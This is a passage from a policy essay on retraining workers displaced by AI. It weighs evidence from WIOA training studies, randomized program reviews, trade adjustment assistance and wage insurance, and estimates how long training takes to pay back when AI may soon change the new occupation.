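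An experiment offers mixed support for these claims and policies. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed 1,725 recruiters pairs of invented CVs for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers, and asked which candidate they would interview. AI skills raised a candidate's chances by about 8 to 15 percentage points. A certificate from a university or technology company usually added little beyond a candidate's own claim to have AI skills, so recruiters seemed willing to accept such claims. But for office assistants without a degree, a university certificate raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work.

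These results are more encouraging for an individual than for a national program. Each recruiter had to choose between two people, so listing AI skills helped one candidate at the other's expense and would have given neither an advantage if both had done it. If 10 million people hold a badge, employers may soon expect it without paying more for it, which is roughly what Payscale found among the companies that had rewritten their adverts.

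Another objection is that what beginners lack is experience. PwC examined the skills that employers had recently added to adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52 percent of the new skills were ones that employers had previously asked of senior staff, such as strategic decision making and managing people, compared with 7 percent in the least exposed occupations. Advert wording is weak evidence, but this fits the falling employment of young workers in exposed occupations and the TechHire employers' preference for experienced applicants. A 20-minute online course cannot teach someone to manage people, and subsidized first jobs or paid internships would address the problem more directly.

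Writers in Tech Policy Press complained that Britain's hub teaches people to be better workers and consumers but not what their rights are, how to negotiate over the use of AI at work, or when not to use it. These omissions are predictable when the lessons come from companies that sell AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) called the current American proposals "a soup, not a plan" and argued for a wider framework that includes "brakes" to buy time. Even the National Skills Coalition, which exists to promote training, asks for better data, income support for people between jobs, and a share of the gains from AI for workers.

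The British government currently plans to measure only how many people finish its AI courses, but it could find out fairly cheaply whether the courses help. Reaching 10 million people will take years, so some workplaces will get the courses before others. If the government chose the order at random and compared workers' pay and employment in tax records, it would know by 2028 whether the courses were worth extending.

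## Retraining workers when AI may soon do the new job

A 20-minute course in using chatbots may help workers who keep their jobs, but those who lose them may need a different occupation, which takes months or years to learn. By then, AI may be able to do much of the new job too. The American public training system is the best place to look for evidence because it has moved many people out of AI-exposed jobs.

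### What trainees from exposed jobs gained

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under WIOA and the law it replaced, for trainees who left the programs between 2012 and 2023. Local offices recorded complete occupation data for only 22 percent of them, so the analysis covers about 108,000.

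The researchers matched each trainee to someone who had received only job search help from a public job center. Both people in a pair finished in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as they could on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics. They then compared their earnings in the nine months after leaving.

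| Trainees | Average quarterly pay before training | Quarterly gain over matched job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a job with high AI exposure | $10,949 | $1,466 |
| Came from a job with low AI exposure | $9,680 | $1,945 |
| Aimed for a job with high AI exposure | $11,530 | $1,039 |
| Aimed for a job with low AI exposure | $9,340 | $2,272 |

The gains are in 2010 dollars, so they would be larger in today's money. For people from exposed jobs, the gain is about 13 percent of their earlier pay, which is a lot for a public program.

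Hyman and colleagues put the penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work at 29 percent. They compare the average earnings gain of workers who did so, $1,039, with the $1,466 average for everyone who came from an exposed job, whatever they aimed for next. The gap widens to 54 percent when the comparison is with workers who aimed for less exposed jobs, who gained $2,272. But those workers had also been earning less, which left them more room to gain, so neither figure isolates the effect of choosing exposed work.

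"AI-intensive" is also a misleading label for these jobs. The exposure score dates from 2017, when seven raters judged how well machine learning suited the tasks in each occupation. The most common jobs in the most exposed fifth were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Probably few of the trainees who aimed for such jobs were learning to build or manage AI systems.

The study's measure of which occupations are "AI retrainable" has the same problem. It counts an occupation if the people who leave it tend to end up with better pay in jobs that are at least as exposed to AI, and 25 to 40 percent of occupations qualify. Legal work ranks highest, largely because paralegals often became insurance claims clerks, a job that Hyman and colleagues themselves say a machine could presumably do. Nursing assistants earned more by becoming registered nurses, but their exposure did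 not change. Former customer service representatives often became truck drivers or furniture movers.

### How far to trust the matched comparison

Caseworkers, not a lottery, decided who got training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this adds an element of chance, since similar people can meet different caseworkers. But a caseworker with a limited budget may well pick the applicants most likely to succeed, for reasons that don't appear in the records. There were also recorded differences between trainees and their matches. Among people from exposed jobs, 30 percent of trainees were already working when they enrolled, compared with 20 percent of their matches.

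The main results cover only people with earnings in all six quarters observed, three before the program and three after. This excludes trainees who never found work, but that doesn't seem to matter, because the estimates hardly changed when the researchers added people with no earnings. The nine-month follow-up is a more serious limit because it is too short to tell whether a new job will last. The data also stop in 2023, before AI agents could do much office work unsupervised.

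A randomized trial of the same federal programs found much worse results. Muhlhausen (2017), in *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, reports that the training was largely ineffective at raising earnings. Muhlhausen wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that generally favors less federal spending, but the experiment was the Labor Department's own. It enrolled people between 2011 and 2013, when unemployment was high. The results probably differ partly because the matched comparison overstates the programs' benefits and partly because training was worth more a decade later.

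In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) used over 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and found that participants rarely moved into less routine work. Many went back to the field they had left. Those who did well mostly recovered their wages without changing the kind of work they did, and Jacobs and Canedy suspect that some would have recovered anyway after an unusually bad spell. Hyman and colleagues, by contrast, saw a lot of movement between occupations. The 23 million records must include many people who got advice but no training, which may explain much of the difference. Jacobs and Canedy stress that their results apply to the effects of computers and to WIOA as it now runs, not to retraining in general.

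### Training when employers are short of workers

Most of the gains that Hyman and colleagues found came from the last few years of their data, when the labor market was tightest. At times in 2022 there were about two job openings for every unemployed American.

A certificate may be worth more when employers have few applicants to choose from. An employer with fifty applicants for a job picks one with experience and has no reason to consider someone who has just finished a course. If only two people apply and neither has experience, the employer may choose the one who took the course. Employers in the TechHire trial preferred experienced people to new trainees, as an employer with many applicants would.

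If this is right, whether there was a real shortage helps to explain whether training raised earnings. The same course could raise pay in a year of real shortage and do nothing in a year when employers only said they were short of people. This would also create a timing problem for AI policy, because governments will feel most pressure to retrain people after AI has put many out of work, when the labor market will be slack.

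By contrast, Card, Kluve and Weber found suggestive evidence that employment programs work better in weak labor markets in a 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations, many of them European. One reason could be that people in the control group find decent work on their own in good times, so a program has less to add.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Card and colleagues covered job search help and subsidized work as well as training, and followed many participants for years. Hyman and colleagues measured one country's training for nine months. Someone who trains in a slump may graduate into a recovery and look like a success three years later. For ordinary recessions, the larger review by Card and colleagues probably deserves more weight. But it is a poor guide to a slump caused by AI, because the recovery might not bring back demand for the same kinds of work.

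In a later version of the New York Fed study, which used data to 2024 and covered 1.9 million training periods, Hyman and colleagues reported that gains for people from exposed jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022 to 2024. People from less exposed jobs had large gains throughout, including before 2020, which suggests that a tight labor market doesn't fully explain the rise. The researchers now credit most of it to people moving out of exposed occupations, and a smaller part to new courses in skills that complement AI. These results are encouraging for training that helps people leave exposed occupations, but they provide much less evidence about training people to work alongside AI.

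### Thirteen years to pay back

The fullest summary of the randomized evidence on training is an August 2026 review by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic published the review, which combined 56 randomized American studies and used the company's AI model to extract the data. According to Anthropic, being offered a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and jobs, reports slightly lower averages from the full review, of two points and $800 a year.

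The typical program lasted six months and trained young or low-income people to be nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders. The review left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational courses in high schools. Community colleges are a big omission, because far more American adults retrain at a local college than through WIOA.

Extra earnings of $1,000 a year take 13 years to match a cost of $13,000, and extra earnings of $800 a year take more than 16. Yet Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that the programs roughly break even, and that the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

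These statements fit together if the gain lasts for much of a working life. With a 3 percent discount rate, a gain of $1,000 a year has to last about 17 years to be worth $13,000 today, and a young trainee has 35 or 40 years of work ahead. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), a machine-written digest of the review and so a weaker source, puts the discounted lifetime gain from ordinary training at $14,146. That is just above the cost, which is consistent with programs roughly breaking even.

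The government's share is part of the same earnings gain, not an additional benefit. If training adds $14,146 to a person's lifetime earnings and $7,000 of that goes to the government, the worker is about $7,100 better off and taxpayers, after paying for the training, are $6,000 worse off.

The payback could be a little shorter, because the gain is an average over everyone offered a place, including people who never started. If the $13,000 is the cost per person who started, and a quarter of those offered a place never started, the cost per offer is $9,750 and the payback takes just under ten years.

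A program that needs 17 years of higher pay to break even may not do so if AI can change the occupation within five. The next table compares the ordinary program with a sector program that raises pay by $5,000 a year. Work Shift reports that a few programs in the review achieved gains of $5,000 to $10,000. The table assumes that both programs cost $13,000 and leaves out discounting.

| How long the new job keeps its pay advantage | Ordinary program ($1,000 a year) | Strong sector program ($5,000 a year) |
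|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10,000 short of the cost | $2,000 above it |
| 5 years | $8,000 short | $12,000 above |
| 13 years | matches the cost | $52,000 above |

Nobody who enrolls knows which row will apply to them, so a yearly risk is more useful. Suppose AI has the same chance, *h*, of permanently ending the advantage each year. The advantage then lasts 1/*h* years on average. An ordinary program pays back its cost only if that average is at least 13 years, so *h* must be below about 8 percent. At a yearly risk of 20 percent, the expected gain is $5,000, well under half the cost. The sector program pays back at a yearly risk of up to 38 percent.

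The prospect of short-lived jobs is therefore a strong argument against average training programs but a weak one against the best. The best programs are hard to copy, though. Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to replicate successful sector programs had often failed, partly because it takes years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand.

The payback time also depends on which earnings estimate is used. Hyman and colleagues estimated that people from exposed jobs gained about $5,900 a year, nearly six times the average in the randomized studies. With a gain of $5,900 a year, an average program would cover its cost in a little over two years. The randomized average is the safer guide for spending decisions, because their matched estimate may partly reflect whom caseworkers chose.

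However, the average gains in past trials could understate what training is worth to some workers. The trials compared trainees with similar people without the training, who in most of the trials could find ordinary jobs. AI might take those jobs away. For example, an office clerk on $40,000 whose occupation is disappearing might be able to get $28,000 elsewhere without training and $36,000 with it. The training would be worth $8,000 a year and pay for itself in about 20 months. Past trials can't show how many people would be in that position.

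But other displaced clerks would be applying for the same jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) identified 6.1 million Americans, 4.2 percent of the workforce they studied, who hold jobs highly exposed to AI and are poorly placed to adapt. Most do clerical or administrative work. Putting all of them through an average program would cost about $79 billion and, on the review's figures, raise employment by 120,000 to 180,000 people. Roodman and Massenkoff write that such effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate." They also caution that sector programs are not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of study to regain their old incomes.

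### How fast the new job could change

For work done entirely on a computer, the yearly risk now looks high. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a professional did. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Two other leading models were at about 21 percent.

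Someone who began a six-month course in such work when the index came out would have finished in April 2026 and had about seven months in the job before that result. The score doesn't mean that 41 percent of freelancers have lost their clients, because agents still failed on most projects and a freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the work. But the score has risen so fast that a course planner can't count on agents continuing to fail at the other 59 percent for long.

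Of the occupations that the reviewed programs trained people for, IT support is the most open to this kind of change, because much of it consists of diagnosing faults from a description and telling somebody what to do. Nursing aides and welders do physical work that the index does not test. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving offices for teaching, health care and the trades, sometimes at a cost. The New York Fed results fit that choice, since people who aimed for less exposed work gained the most.

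AI can also change an occupation without eliminating it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person rose, and junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Managers increasingly wanted people with autonomy and judgment and put less weight on technical expertise. Anthropic sells these agents and is not a typical employer, so other firms may take years to see similar changes, if they ever do. Still, the change in what its managers want weakens the case for short courses, which mostly teach technical tasks.

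Some programs are already rewriting their courses. In *A program that taught Philly kids to code*, Redelmeier (2026) describes Launchpad Philly, which started in 2022 by teaching coding to high school students and recent graduates in Philadelphia. Four years later, it is replacing much of the coding instruction with AI skills and project management. Changing the curriculum quickly is a strength, but it doesn't help the students who took the earlier version.

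Forecasts of wider automation disagree by decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes that economist, Peter McCrory, as writing in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market." Both could be right, because McCrory was describing current conditions and Amodei was making a forecast.

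*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives estimates from experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) of when AI would reach a more demanding milestone, outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They answered in April and May, before the model that scored 41.3 percent came out.

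The 2047 forecast doesn't tell trainees when their own jobs will be at risk. An employer can replace a claims clerk as soon as AI handles claims adequately and cheaply, long before it beats the best lawyers and architects. *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, from the nonprofit Windfall Trust, points out that scores of what AI could do don't show whether employers are investing in AI or changing their hiring. Course planners need forecasts for individual occupations over about five years, and hardly anyone publishes those.

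### What trade adjustment programs showed

The United States has tried before to compensate workers hurt by a particular economic change. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, was for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It offered them training, income while they trained, help finding a job and money to relocate. Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

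Evaluations of the program have produced conflicting results. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning less four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent so long in training. Benjamin Hyman, who later led the New York Fed study, found a much better result in a 2018 paper. He used the fact that laid-off workers' petitions were assigned almost at random to government investigators, some of whom approved far more than others. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than those who were turned down, but by the end of the decade their annual earnings were no higher.

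Hyman's method deals better with hidden differences between the groups, and his result suggests that help for displaced workers can pay for itself even if the advantage fades. But his method cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the income support and relocation money that came with it. Roodman and Massenkoff consider the evidence limited and think the program helped mainly by giving people time to recover, so that losing a job did not lead to something worse. They think the program is worth considering for people whose employers demonstrably fired them because of AI.

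The condition that job losses be "demonstrably" due to AI is hard to meet. Investigators could check a petition about imports against trade statistics and customers' purchases. No such records exist for AI, and employers have their own reasons for blaming it or keeping quiet about it. A more basic problem is that the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is among beginners whom firms never hired. They have no layoff to petition about, so a program modeled on trade adjustment would mostly miss them. Help based on lost income or failure to find work, whatever the cause, seems more practical.

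### Other ways to spend the money

Workers may struggle to find jobs for reasons other than a lack of skills. Work Shift describes a 2026 paper by Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, who asks policymakers to decide which of four problems young workers face: they lack skills, they and the employers who want them fail to find each other, there are too few entry-level jobs, or beginners at first cost employers more than they are worth. Training addresses only the first of these, and Lipson accepts that it cannot make up for a fall in hiring.

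Broader education protects workers against a wrong guess about which occupation will last. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We must diversify our workforce bets* that Congress should not tie retraining money to health care, the obvious growth sector today, because larger growth sectors may appear elsewhere. It also wants Congress to fund several types of training. But broader courses take longer. Two years at college costs a displaced clerk two years of wages, and a 55-year-old has little time to earn them back, so broader education makes most sense for the young.

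**Employer-led training**, such as apprenticeship, starts with a job. Jacobs and Canedy found that it had the highest success rate in the WIOA records. Their comparison can't show how much of that success was due to the training, since employers choose their apprentices and presumably choose promising ones. Still, an employer who pays an apprentice's wages has a reason to avoid occupations that AI is about to take over. Governments can expand apprenticeship quickly if they are willing to pay. Lipson cites France, where participation more than doubled to a million within five years, with a large subsidy for each apprentice. Such subsidies risk paying for training that firms would have provided anyway.

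**Wage insurance** pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that lower pay in the next job might be a better target for insurance than unemployment, because it accounts for most of what displaced workers lose and unemployment insurance does not cover it.

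Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A clerk who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program covered its own cost through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

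On that evidence, wage insurance looks like a better use of public money than the average training program. Nobody has to predict which occupations will survive, and someone whose second job also disappears has not wasted six months on a course. But it pays nothing to people who can't find any job, and two years of payments will not make up for a permanent fall in pay. The evidence also comes from workers around 50 in an economy with plenty of other jobs.

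**Income support** is the only one of the four that still works when there are too few jobs. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework sorts its proposals by how bad unemployment gets, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. If unemployment is around 5 percent, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax incentives for firms to keep staff, and investment accounts for everyone. At about 10 percent, its main proposal is to extend unemployment insurance automatically, and it also recommends retraining. Anthropic also considers a future in which AI becomes a general substitute for human labor and output doubles while wages collapse. Retraining would then be nearly useless, because no occupation would be short of workers.

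Researchers at Brookings would combine all of these approaches. Their framework includes "brakes" on automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and longer-term "shifts." It organizes a long list of measures sensibly but does not rank them by funding priority.

Income support and wage insurance are the safest places to start, because their value does not depend on a forecast for a particular occupation. The strongest sector programs come next, expanded only as fast as they can grow and remain effective. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding one leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results. Clerical workers would be an obvious choice, because Manning and Aguirre found that many of them are both exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. A randomized trial could offer some of them the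 program and others wage insurance, and follow both groups for at least five years, long enough to see whether AI has reached the new jobs.
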